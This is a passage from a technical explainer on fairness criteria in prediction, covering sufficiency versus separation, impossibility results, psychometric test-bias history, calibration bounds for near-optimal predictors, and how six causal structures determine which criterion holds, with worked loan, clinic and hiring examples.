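Suppose the lender's precision is 0.8 and its false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.35. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group a and 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.11 in group b. The lender cannot raise group b's rate to 0.20 by changing the false negative rate while keeping the precision at 0.8. Even if every repayer in group b got a loan, the false positive rate would reach only 0.13.

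A decision can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates differ, yet still fail sufficiency. Suppose it selects half the people with Y = 1 in each group and nobody else. Precision is 1 and the error rates are equal in both groups, so predictive parity and equalized odds hold whatever the base rates. But if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.35, a third of the people rejected in the first group have Y = 1, compared with 21% in the second. Sufficiency fails because it requires these proportions to be equal too.

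The identity accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found. In the full sample of 7,214 defendants, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If both groups had matched these figures, their base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The observed rates were 45% and 23%. Chouldechova concludes that the imbalance was no coincidence and that no instrument with equal precision for both groups could have avoided it.

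The imbalance can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives higher-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the two races is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were two years longer than the minimum, then at the COMPAS rates, black defendants who do not reoffend would receive sentences averaging five months longer than those of white defendants who do not reoffend.

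### The earlier dispute over educational tests

Psychologists had much of this argument four decades earlier. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) examined whether the SAT, an American college admission test, predicted grades equally well for black and white students at three integrated colleges. Her criterion was a weaker form of sufficiency. At two colleges she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines, which give the expected grade at each test score. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. Her work became widely known through a 1968 journal article.

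Robert Thorndike and others objected that this approach ignored the unequal error rates that arise when groups have different base rates, which was ProPublica's complaint in another setting. In 1971 Richard Darlington put the rival criteria into a common form, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, recount. Let ρ_AR be the correlation between group and test score, ρ_AY the correlation between group and later performance, and ρ_RY the correlation between score and performance. Cleary's criterion becomes

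ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY.

Another criterion, the relative of separation, requires the group to have no correlation with the score once performance is held fixed. It becomes

ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY.

Hutchinson and Mitchell add that both translations probably require normally distributed variables. The two right-hand sides are equal only if ρ_AY = 0 or the score predicts performance perfectly, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later.

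The requirements of the two criteria also move further apart as a test gets worse. Suppose group and performance correlate at 0.2. For a test that correlates with performance at 0.5, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, and the other criterion requires 0.1. With a weaker test, the first figure rises and the second falls. A test whose correlation with performance is below 0.2 cannot satisfy Cleary's criterion, because the required correlation would be above 1. Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. This corresponds to ρ_AR = ρ_AY and lies between the other two criteria. Darlington objected that such "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

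By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had considered both equalized odds and sufficiency for decisions, under other names. Research on such definitions then largely stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, wrote in 2001 that decades of work had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair.

### Measuring ability and predicting performance

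A later branch of psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, replaced the outcome with underlying ability, which nobody can observe. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group, which is separation with ability in place of Y. A test has predictive invariance if the regression of later performance on the score is the same in every group, which is Cleary's condition.

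Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, suggest that many psychologists thought these two properties were nearly the same. Roger Millsap had shown in 1997 that the two properties conflict in a standard model with one underlying ability, except in unusual cases. His *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which the intercepts of regression lines differ between groups even though the tests measure the same thing in the same way in each group.

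The two criteria usually conflict because test scores contain noise. Suppose that ability averages 110 in one group and 90 in another, and that ability and noise have equal variance within each group. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a person's ability is halfway between their score and their group's average. Someone who scores 100 then has an expected ability of 105 in the first group and 95 in the second, so a common regression line will underpredict the first person's performance and overpredict the second's. Studies of ability tests have often found such overprediction for lower-scoring minorities. A test that measures everyone in the same way, as this one does, can produce it, although some researchers read it as bias in the minority's favour.

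Borsboom and colleagues describe a second conflict, which arises when a continuous ability is divided into "suitable" and "unsuitable". In their example, everyone with ability above 0 is suitable, and the test accepts scores above 0. Because scores are noisy, a person of ability 1 fails 16% of the time and a person of ability 2 fails 2% of the time, whatever their group. In one group, 80% of people have ability 1 and 20% have ability 2, and in the other these shares are reversed. Everyone in both groups is suitable, yet the test rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second, because people in the first group are closer to the cutoff. Separation given ability therefore does not guarantee separation given suitability.

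Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct some errors in that paper and extend its result beyond normal distributions. They also compare it with the 2016 and 2017 theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova, who had apparently rediscovered the problem independently. Those theorems can be read as showing that if error rates are equal across groups, predictive values differ. Under measurement invariance, both error rates and predictive values generally differ. When the groups' abilities are equally spread out, the group with the higher average ability has the higher true positive rate and precision, and the other group has the higher true negative rate.

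### Which criterion gives way

None of these results is a reason to prefer one criterion over the other. Exchanging R and Y turns sufficiency into separation and leaves the positivity condition unchanged, so the general proof is symmetric in the two criteria. The proof shows only that both cannot hold together, and a badly made score can fail both.

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve such conflicts, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Professional standards for testing, by contrast, have followed Cleary's predictive definition of bias. Borsboom and colleagues prefer measurement invariance, because a test could count as unbiased under the predictive definition and still give equally able people different expected scores depending on their ethnic background. Even so, they doubt that anyone can define fair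 test use unambiguously.

The theorems also leave open the factual question of whether the most accurate predictor satisfies sufficiency, separation or neither, because they apply to any score, accurate or not, and use only the joint distribution of R, Y and A.

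## What an optimal predictor that knows the group satisfies

The group-aware optimal predictor, E[Y | X, A], is calibrated within groups in every population, whatever the causal graph, so it satisfies sufficiency. By the impossibility theorems, it therefore fails separation whenever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, again regardless of the graph.

### Why the group-aware score is calibrated

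Take the members of group a who have score r. They may have many different combinations of features, but the outcome rate within each combination is r, because that is how the optimal predictor sets its scores. Pooling several sets of people who all have outcome rate r gives a larger set with the same rate. With R = E[Y | X, A], the argument in symbols is

E[Y | R, A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | R, A ] = E[R | R, A] = R.

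The first equality holds because X and A together determine R, so one can average the outcome first over people with the same features and group, and then over everyone with the same score and group. The result equals R, so the predictor is calibrated within groups. It also satisfies sufficiency, because the result depends on A only through R.

The proof needs no causal assumptions, so the features may be causes of the outcome, effects of it, or a mixture. Pfohl and colleagues consider six causal structures, which differ in the direction of prediction and in where the groups differ. The group-aware optimal predictor satisfies sufficiency in all six, but none guarantees separation. They also simulated data from each structure, trained a standard machine-learning method on 50,000 cases, and tested it on 20,000 more. The models that had the group as an input were calibrated for every group in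 every structure.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, give the same proof and add that it also holds when the predictor uses only some of the features. Suppose a lender knows ten facts about each applicant but predicts from only two of them and the group. Its scores are still calibrated if it predicts optimally from those inputs. If it uses only the group, it gets the base-rate score, which is also calibrated.

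The argument also applies to any other group that the inputs determine. If the features include age, the optimal score is calibrated among people over 40, and among people over 40 in group a. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduces the term "multicalibration" for approximate calibration across a large collection of possibly overlapping groups, and notes that the true probabilities are multicalibrated for every such collection.

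### The clinic's scores

In both groups, the clinic's test detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, but half of group a is ill, compared with only a fifth of group b. Bayes' rule gives the group-aware scores.

| Clinic example | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Score after a positive test | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score after a negative test | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| Mean score among the ill | 0.68 | 0.41 |
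| Mean score among the healthy | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Each score is the true share of patients with that test result and group who are ill, so sufficiency holds. Adding the group to the predictor breaks separation, which the test result alone satisfied. If the clinic treats everyone who scores above 0.6, it treats 80% of the ill patients in group a and none of those in group b.

The lender's scores stay at 0.8 and 0.2, because the group adds nothing to income.

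### How far the optimal score is from separation

Liu and colleagues measure the failure of separation with the separation gap. For each person, they compute the distance between the mean score among people with the same outcome and group and the mean score among everyone with that outcome. The separation gap is the average of these distances over the population. If the gap is positive, separation fails, but separation can also fail when the gap is zero, because the gap compares only means.

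For the group-aware optimal score, Liu and colleagues prove that

separation gap ≥ C × Q.

Q is the spread of base rates, the average distance between a person's group base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the outcome's variance that the inputs leave unexplained, E[Var(Y | X, A)] / Var(Y). It is 0 if the inputs determine the outcome and 1 if they carry no information about it.

A short version of the proof uses the fact that a calibrated score has a mean equal to the base rate. Let q be the overall base rate, and let M₁ and M₀ be the mean scores of everyone with and without the outcome. Let q_a, m₁ and m₀ be the same quantities within group a. The average distance for members of group a is

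q_a |m₁ − M₁| + (1 − q_a) |m₀ − M₀|.

This is at least as large as |q_a (m₁ − M₁) + (1 − q_a)(m₀ − M₀)|. Calibration gives q_a m₁ + (1 − q_a) m₀ = q_a and q M₁ + (1 − q) M₀ = q, and substituting these turns the expression into

|q_a − q| × (1 − (M₁ − M₀)).

For a calibrated score, M₁ − M₀ is the share of the outcome's variance that the score explains, so 1 − (M₁ − M₀) is C. Averaging over groups gives C × Q.

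In the clinic, the overall base rate is 0.35 and each group is 0.15 away from it, so Q = 0.15. The variance left in the outcome is 0.16 in group a and 0.118 in group b, or 0.139 on average. The total variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so C ≈ 0.61 and the bound is about 0.092. The actual gap is also 0.092, because group a has the higher mean score among both the ill and the healthy, which makes the inequality in the proof an equality.

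Better features reduce the gap. If the clinic had no test and gave each patient their group's base rate, C would be 0.90 and the gap 0.135. A perfect test would bring both to zero. More records of the same features would not reduce the gap, because C and Q describe the population, not the sample.

### Predictors that are nearly optimal

No real model is exactly optimal. Liu and colleagues therefore ask how far a score can be from calibration and sufficiency if it is close to the optimum. They measure closeness by excess risk, which is the score's expected loss minus that of the group-aware optimal predictor. For any score R, they define

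calibration gap = E| R − E[Y | R, A] |

sufficiency gap = E| E[Y | R] − E[Y | R, A] |.

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among people with the same score and group. The sufficiency gap compares that same rate with the outcome rate among everyone who has the score. Their main theorem is that both gaps are at most

4 √(excess risk / κ).

A score that misses the true probability by d adds at least κd² to the expected loss, where the constant κ depends on the loss function. For squared loss, κ = 1, and for logarithmic loss with natural logarithms, κ = 2. The paper's value of 2/log 2 is correct for logarithmic loss with logarithms to base 2.

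The reasoning is easiest to follow for squared loss, where the excess risk is the average of (R − P)² and P = E[Y | X, A] is the true probability. Among people with the same score and group, the outcome rate is the average of P. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, so its mean squared distance from R is at most the excess risk. A mean absolute distance never exceeds the root of the mean squared distance, so the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk). The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap, because E[Y | R] is at least as close to E[Y | R, A] in mean square as any other function of the score, including R itself. This argument replaces the 4 in the theorem with 1.

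The constant cannot be smaller. In the earlier example, applicants repay 30% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, and all get a score of 40%. If all applicants were like these, each score would differ from the true probability by 0.1, so the excess risk would be 0.01. Its square root is 0.1, which is the size of both gaps.

Because of the square root, even a small excess risk can allow a noticeable gap. An excess risk of 0.0001 allows a gap of 0.01, and halving the largest possible gap requires cutting the excess risk to a quarter. Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. In their construction, a person's features are a point on a circle, and the chance of the outcome rises from 1/4 at one point to 3/4 at the opposite point. A line through the centre, in a random direction, divides people into two groups. A learner with n examples must estimate the direction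 in which the chance rises, and is typically off by an angle of order 1/√n. The excess risk grows with the square of that angle, so it is of order 1/n, but the gaps grow in proportion to the angle, so they are of order 1/√n. No method that fits a linear score to these data can reliably do better.

Near-optimal scores also inherit the failure of separation. For any score,

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 √(excess risk / κ).

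The minimum expected squared loss in the clinic is 0.139. Any score that comes within 0.002 of that figure must violate separation.

### Where excess risk comes from

A model trained without the group can still have a low excess risk, depending on how much the group would have added. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk of a model trained on X into three parts:

- **Estimation error** is the difference between the model's loss and that of the best model of the same type. It shrinks as the training data grow.
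- **Model error** is the difference between that best model's loss and the loss of the group-blind optimal predictor. A more flexible type of model reduces it.
- **Missing information** is E[Var(E[Y | X, A] | X)], which measures how much the true probability varies between groups among people with the same features. It is what a predictor loses by not knowing the group.

In the example of the 40% score, the missing information is 0.01 and accounts for all of the excess risk. Neither more data nor a more flexible model would reduce it. It is zero if the group can be determined from the features, or if knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction once the features are known.

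### Experiments on incomes and arrests

Liu and colleagues tested their results on two datasets. Adult, a standard benchmark, contains 14 features of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Broward County data, derived from ProPublica's, contain seven features of 7,214 people, and the task is to predict reoffending. They trained logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, on 80% of each dataset. They sorted the remaining people by score into ten bins and compared outcome rates between groups within each bin.

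With all of Adult's features as inputs, including gender and race, the scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for black and white people. Removing the group variable made them only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every bin. The scores also came close to sufficiency for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender, with intervals that overlapped in all or most bins. Overlapping intervals are fairly weak evidence of equal rates, especially in small groups, where the intervals are wide.

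On Adult, the loss and the sufficiency gap both fell as the training set grew to about 10,000 people, and the sufficiency gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Removing features or penalising large weights, which makes the model cruder, raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap. These comparisons are indirect evidence for the theorem, because calculating the excess risk requires the optimal loss, which nobody knows for real data.

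The results for Broward County were similar but noisier. The sufficiency gap for race fell with more training data, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. The sufficiency gap for gender stayed at about 0.03 throughout. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the estimate averages absolute differences between rates in small bins, and these differences come out above zero even when the true rates are equal.

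Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups without special intervention. They add that people should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in the given application.

### Small groups

A predictor can have a low average loss and still make large errors on a small group. For a group that is a share p of the population, the limit on each gap grows by a factor of 1/√p, so it is ten times as large for a group of 1% as for the whole population. Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which the gaps for a small group are of order 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of its members among n training examples. A group with 100 members in a dataset of a million may therefore have scores no better calibrated than those from a dataset of 100 people.

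Pfohl and colleagues found an apparent case in Californian census data. A model that predicted whether income exceeded $50,000 without using race or ethnicity violated sufficiency for the group labelled "Other". Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct the violation, but training a separate model for each group did. They suggest that the model with the extra input was suboptimal for this group because the data contained relatively few of its members.

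*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a method that achieves low excess risk in every group above a given share of the population. The number of examples it needs scales inversely with that share, the same rate as for learning about a single group of that size.

### Restricted types of model

A predictor that takes the group as an input can still violate sufficiency if its form is too restrictive. Suppose a feature is equally common in two groups of equal size. In group a, 80% of people with the feature have the outcome, as do 20% of those without it. In group b, 50% have the outcome whether or not they have the feature. A logistic regression with one weight for the feature and one for the group must use the same feature weight in both groups. With unlimited data, it gives people in both groups a score of 0.65 if they have the feature and 0.35 if they don't.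 Among people who score 0.65, the outcome rate is 80% in group a and 50% in group b, so sufficiency fails. Letting the feature's weight differ between groups fixes this.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, note that the logistic regression with the lowest expected loss need not be calibrated, even over the whole population. They consider results like Liu and colleagues' limited because those results guarantee calibration only for predictors close to the true probabilities, and common types of model may not include any such predictor.

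Their own theorem drops that requirement for neural networks. It applies to predictors that minimise squared loss among all networks of n nodes, and to groups that a network of k nodes can identify. For any α between 0 and 1, these predictors are multicalibrated on these groups to within √α, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. If a network were miscalibrated by more than √α on one of the groups, attaching a small correcting network would lower its loss by more than α. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the best achievable loss can fall by that much at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss must be multicalibrated to within √α.

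Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading this as "fairness comes for free", since the theorem does not cover the algorithms people use to train networks or the amount of data they need. In the experiments of *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), minimising the loss often failed to produce multicalibration, but a further processing step reliably did. Recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out. For example, correcting women's scores also changes scores within the group of older people, some of whom are women.

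### Calibrated scores that are still poor

A low excess risk guarantees a small sufficiency gap, but the reverse is false. If the clinic replaces each patient's score with the base rate of the patient's group, the calibration gap and the sufficiency gap both stay at zero, but the expected squared loss rises from 0.139 to 0.205. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that a badly fitted model with severe fairness problems can pass a test for sufficiency. An auditor who finds that a score satisfies sufficiency must therefore still check whether it uses the available features well, for instance by comparing its loss with that of other models trained on the same data.

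## Which criterion holds under each causal structure

A lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's group has to predict from the features X alone. Its best possible score is the group-blind optimal predictor, E[Y | X]. Whether this score satisfies sufficiency, separation or neither depends on the causal graph.

Pfohl and colleagues determine which criterion holds under each of six causal graphs. The graphs' names come from research on distribution shift, in which a model trained on one population, such as one hospital's patients, makes predictions about another. Here the populations are groups within the same data.

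| Structure | Direction of prediction | Graph | Independence it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Causal | A ↔ X → Y | Y ⊥ A given X |
| Outcome shift | Causal | X → Y ↔ A | X ⊥ A |
| Complex causal shift | Causal | A ↔ X → Y ↔ A | None |
| Label shift | Anticausal | A ↔ Y → X | X ⊥ A given Y |
| Presentation shift | Anticausal | Y → X ↔ A | Y ⊥ A |
| Complex anticausal shift | Anticausal | A ↔ Y → X ↔ A | None |

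A appears twice in the complex structures because two-headed arrows join it to both X and Y. Each of the other four graphs lacks one of those arrows, so by d-separation it implies one independence. Under outcome shift, for example, the only path between X and A has two arrowheads meeting at Y, so X ⊥ A unless we condition on Y. A group-blind predictor computes R from X alone, which adds an arrow X → R to every graph.

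### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the groups differ in their features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. Predicting income from census data fits this structure fairly closely. Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity to features such as age, education, occupation and working hours did comparatively little to improve predictions of which Californians earned more than $50,000.

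Since Y ⊥ A | X, the optimal predictor is the same whether or not it uses A. It therefore satisfies sufficiency, as the lender's score does in the loan example.

Separation is not guaranteed, because holding Y fixed does not block the path A ↔ X → R. The lender gives the high score to 80% of repayers in group a and 57% in group b, and to 20% of defaulters in group a and 8% in group b. The gap among repayers arises because 43% of group b's repayers have no steady income, compared with 20% of group a's. It also arises because the lender cannot tell in advance which people without a steady income will repay.

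The lower bound that Liu and colleagues proved for the separation gap applies here too, because the blind score is also the group-aware optimum. In the loan example, the bound and the actual gap are both 0.049.

Under covariate shift, a group-blind score can violate sufficiency if it is too coarse. Suppose applicants with a steady income, an occasional income and no income repay 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, respectively, in both groups. A lender gives the same score to everyone with any income. If half of the people with that score in group a have a steady income, 65% of them repay. If only a fifth do in group b, 56% repay. The score therefore violates sufficiency, even though group is irrelevant to repayment once the lender knows an applicant's type of income. A group-blind score always satisfies sufficiency under covariate shift if it gives different scores to people with different chances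 of repaying, as the optimal score does.

### Outcome shift

Under outcome shift, the groups have the same distribution of features, but the same features lead to different outcome rates. Economists have created this structure by sending employers made-up CVs with names assigned at random. The CVs with typically white names led to more calls from employers than those with typically Black names, although they were no better on average.

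A small hiring example has the same structure.

| Hiring example | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Have a relevant qualification | 50% | 50% |
| Get a job offer, among those with the qualification | 60% | 40% |
| Get a job offer, among those without | 20% | 20% |

The groups are equally large, so the group-blind optimal score is 0.5 for applicants with the qualification and 0.2 for the rest. Sufficiency fails because 60% of the people who score 0.5 in group a get an offer, compared with 40% in group b. In the graph, an arrow goes directly from A to Y, and holding the score fixed cannot block it.

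Separation fails as well. Among people who get an offer, 75% in group a and 67% in group b have the higher score. Among those who don't, the figures are 33% and 43%. The features are unrelated to the group, but arrows from both point to the outcome Y, so holding Y fixed makes them dependent. A rejected applicant from group b is more likely to have the qualification than one from group a, because employers turned down a larger share of the qualified applicants in group b.

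The blind score satisfies demographic parity. Half of each group scores 0.5, and any other score computed from X alone would also have the same distribution in both groups. An employer who checked only for demographic parity would miss that the score overestimates the prospects of qualified people in group b by ten percentage points and underestimates those of qualified people in group a by the same amount.

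### Complex causal shift

Groups can differ both in how their features are distributed and in how the outcome depends on those features. In a second census task, Pfohl and colleagues predicted which low-income Californians had public health insurance, using features such as age, disability, employment and citizenship. Adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, so these features do not account for all the differences in coverage. If the features cause coverage and are unevenly distributed across the groups, as seems likely, the structure is complex causal shift, but nobody has established the true causal graph for these data.

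Now change one number in the loan example. A quarter of group b still has a steady income, but only 60% of those people repay, compared with 80% in group a. The formula that averages the group-aware scores gives the group-blind score for applicants with a steady income. Two thirds of them belong to group a, so the score is

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.73.

This score is closer to the true repayment rate for group a, which supplies more of the applicants. At this score, 80% of group a and 60% of group b repay, so sufficiency fails. Among repayers, 80% in group a and 50% in group b get the higher score, so separation fails too. The graph implies no independence among X, Y and A, so neither criterion follows from it.

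### Label shift

In anticausal prediction, the simplest difference between groups is in the base rate. Under this difference, called label shift, the outcome is more common in one group but affects the features in the same way in both. An HIV test is a reasonable example, because it works about equally well in populations with very different infection rates.

The clinic example has this structure. A positive test gives a group-blind score of 0.68, and a negative test gives 0.12. In both groups, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones score 0.68, so separation holds. Sufficiency fails:

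| Clinic example, group-blind score | Ill in group a | Ill in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.68 (positive test) | 80% | 50% |
| Score 0.12 (negative test) | 20% | 6% |

The score is too low for everyone in group a and too high for everyone in group b. If the clinic treats people who score above 0.6, it treats 80% of the ill in each group, but half of the patients it treats in group b are healthy, compared with a fifth in group a.

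Under label shift, any score computed from X alone satisfies separation, whether or not it is optimal. The clinic could reverse its scores, or replace them with arbitrary numbers that depend only on the test result, and separation would still hold. A poor model therefore cannot explain why a group-blind score violates separation, although it can explain a violation of sufficiency under covariate shift. Apart from sampling noise, a violation of separation means that the groups differ in some way other than label shift.

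Adding the group to the clinic's inputs lowers the expected squared loss from 0.150 to 0.139 but raises the separation gap from zero to 0.092.

Separation also continues to hold if the disease later becomes more or less common. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the groups' base rates change, equalized odds is unaffected but demographic parity shifts. Suppose the share of group b that is ill rises from 20% to 30%. The test still detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. But the share of group b that tests positive rises from 32% to 38%, and the share of those positives who are ill rises from 50% to 63%. According to the same paper, apart from degenerate cases, only trivial classifiers can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates.

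Label shift is a strong assumption, because a yes-or-no outcome can hide differences among people with the same outcome. Suppose a test detects 90% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones in both groups. If two thirds of the cases in group a are advanced, the test detects 80% of that group's cases. If one third of the cases in group b are advanced, it detects 70%. Separation fails, even though the test works equally well in both groups for patients at the same stage. Label shift holds here when the outcome is defined as the stage of the disease, but not when it is defined as whether the patient has the disease.

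### Presentation shift

Under presentation shift, the groups have the same base rate, but the outcome affects the observed features differently in each. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. They tend to read too high on dark skin, so doctors who rely on them miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in other patients. If low oxygen is equally common in both groups, the readings are a case of presentation shift alone.

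Suppose half of each group is ill. A test detects 80% of ill people in group a but only 60% in group b, and it wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in both groups. The group-blind optimal score is 0.78 after a positive test and 0.27 after a negative one.

| Presentation shift, group-blind score | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among those who score 0.78 | 80% | 75% |
| Ill, among those who score 0.27 | 20% | 33% |
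| Score 0.78, among the ill | 80% | 60% |
| Score 0.78, among the healthy | 20% | 20% |

The last two rows show that separation fails, as expected when the test works less well for one group. Sufficiency also fails because two arrows meet at X, which makes Y and A dependent among people with the same test result or score, even though they are independent in the whole population. A negative result is less reassuring for a patient in group b because the test misses more cases in that group.

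Equal base rates therefore don't ensure that an optimal predictor satisfies either criterion. Adding group membership as an input changes group b's scores to 0.75 and 0.33 and restores sufficiency. But it doesn't identify the ill people whom the test missed, so separation still fails. The mean score among the ill is 0.68 in group a and 0.58 in group b.

### Complex anticausal shift

Groups often differ both in how common a disease is and in how it presents. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) points out that some patient characteristics causally affect the condition doctors are trying to diagnose, as body mass index affects heart disease. If body mass also affects diagnostic test results, groups defined by body mass differ in both ways.

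Hospital records are another case. *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* notes that income, education and discrimination affect both how people get a diagnosis and how often they can visit a hospital. As these factors vary, so do both the disease risk for a given record and the records of people with a given disease. The paper calls these combined changes "compound" shifts and describes them as more typical of real data than pure covariate or label shift.

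In the clinic example, suppose the base rates are the original 50% and 20%, but the test detects 80% of ill patients in group a and 60% in group b. A positive test now gives a group-blind score of 0.67. Sufficiency fails because 80% of patients with this score are ill in group a, compared with 43% in group b. Separation fails because 80% of ill patients in group a receive this score, compared with 60% in group b.

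### The criteria for both predictors

Pfohl and colleagues tabulate which criteria follow from each graph. A tick means that the graph guarantees the criterion for an optimal predictor.

| Structure | Group-blind: sufficiency | Group-blind: separation | Group-aware: sufficiency | Group-aware: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Outcome shift | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Complex causal shift | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
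| Label shift | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Presentation shift | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Complex anticausal shift | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

A cross means that the causal structure doesn't guarantee the criterion, though the criterion may still hold. Suppose employers in the hiring example consider two qualifications, law and accounting, which are equally common in both groups. In group a, 60% of lawyers and 40% of accountants get an offer, and in group b these figures are reversed. This is outcome shift, so the table has crosses for both criteria in the group-blind columns. But a group-blind predictor gives every applicant with either qualification a score of 0.5, and half of them get an offer in each group, because the errors for lawyers cancel the errors for accountants. If applicants with neither qualification get an offer 20% of the time in both groups, the score satisfies both sufficiency and separation. This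 depends on the exact numbers, and would no longer be true if one group had slightly more lawyers.

Some crosses mark a criterion that must fail, because no score can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. In that case, the group-blind optimal predictor satisfies sufficiency and must violate separation under covariate shift, while under label shift it satisfies separation and must violate sufficiency. The group-aware predictor must violate separation under any causal structure where the same conditions hold.

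In the other four structures, the group-blind predictor has crosses for both criteria because it averages over groups that need different scores and depends on features whose relation to the outcome varies by group. The impossibility theorem alone would not rule out a guarantee for one criterion, since one could hold without the other.

None of the six graphs guarantees that the score and outcome have the same joint distribution in every group, whether or not the predictor uses the group as an input. Performance measures that depend on both, such as precision or average loss, can therefore differ between groups even for an optimal predictor. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represent populations with real disparities.

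### How the choice of features changes the structure

Which of the six structures applies depends on the features recorded as much as on the population. A lender can move from one structure to another by recording more or less about the same applicants.

Suppose repayment depends on income and existing debts, and the group gives no further information about repayment once the lender knows both. Among applicants with a steady income, 90% of those without debts repay, and 60% of those with debts do. A third of the steady-income applicants in group a have debts, compared with two thirds in group b. When the lender uses both features, the difference between the groups is covariate shift, and the optimal group-blind score satisfies sufficiency.

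If the lender stops recording debts, the structure changes from covariate shift to complex causal shift, even though the applicants are the same. Among applicants with a steady income, 80% of group a repay, compared with 70% of group b. If group a supplies two thirds of these applicants, as in the original loan example, the lender's new score for them is 0.77, which is too low for group a and too high for group b.

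When the data include debts, one path in the graph from group (A) to repayment (Y) is A ↔ debts → Y, and holding debts fixed blocks it. If debts are hidden, this path becomes a two-headed arrow, A ↔ Y, which can't be blocked by holding any of the remaining variables fixed.

Additional features can also restore covariate shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) studies predictors that move between environments with different hidden causes. It finds that variables can improve prediction if they are informative about the outcome or those hidden causes, even when they do not cause the outcome. For the lender, a record of recent credit applications might partly stand in for debts. But in the CV experiments, employers responded to the applicant's apparent race, so no further fact about skills or experience would make the group irrelevant.

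Under label shift, by contrast, a clinic can drop a feature without breaking separation, though the scores may become less accurate. If two tests taken together are independent of the group given the illness, then each of them alone is too. Adding a feature can break separation. If the clinic starts to use a patient's postcode and the groups live in different areas, separation fails because two equally ill patients from different groups may get different scores even with the same test result.

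### Features that reveal the group

The group-blind and group-aware optimal predictors coincide when the features fully determine the group, and they nearly coincide when the features almost always identify it. Pfohl and colleagues call this condition subgroup separability. Medical images are an example, since models can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Under this condition, both predictors behave as they would under covariate shift, even if the underlying graph is different. The group-blind predictor therefore approximately satisfies sufficiency.

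The clinic example shows how the change happens when we add a clue, such as a postcode, that identifies the patient's true group with a fixed probability, regardless of illness or test result. At 50% the clue gives no information about the group, and at 100% it reveals the group.

| How often the clue is right | Score after a positive test, clue points to a / b | Calibration gap | Mean score among the ill, group a / b |
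|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.099 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.78 / 0.54 | 0.037 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.68 / 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 / 0.41 |

As the clue to a patient's group becomes more accurate, the scores become better calibrated within groups, but ill patients in group b score further below ill patients in group a. If a clinic removed the group from its inputs to keep error rates equal, a clue that is right 90% of the time would undo most of the benefit.

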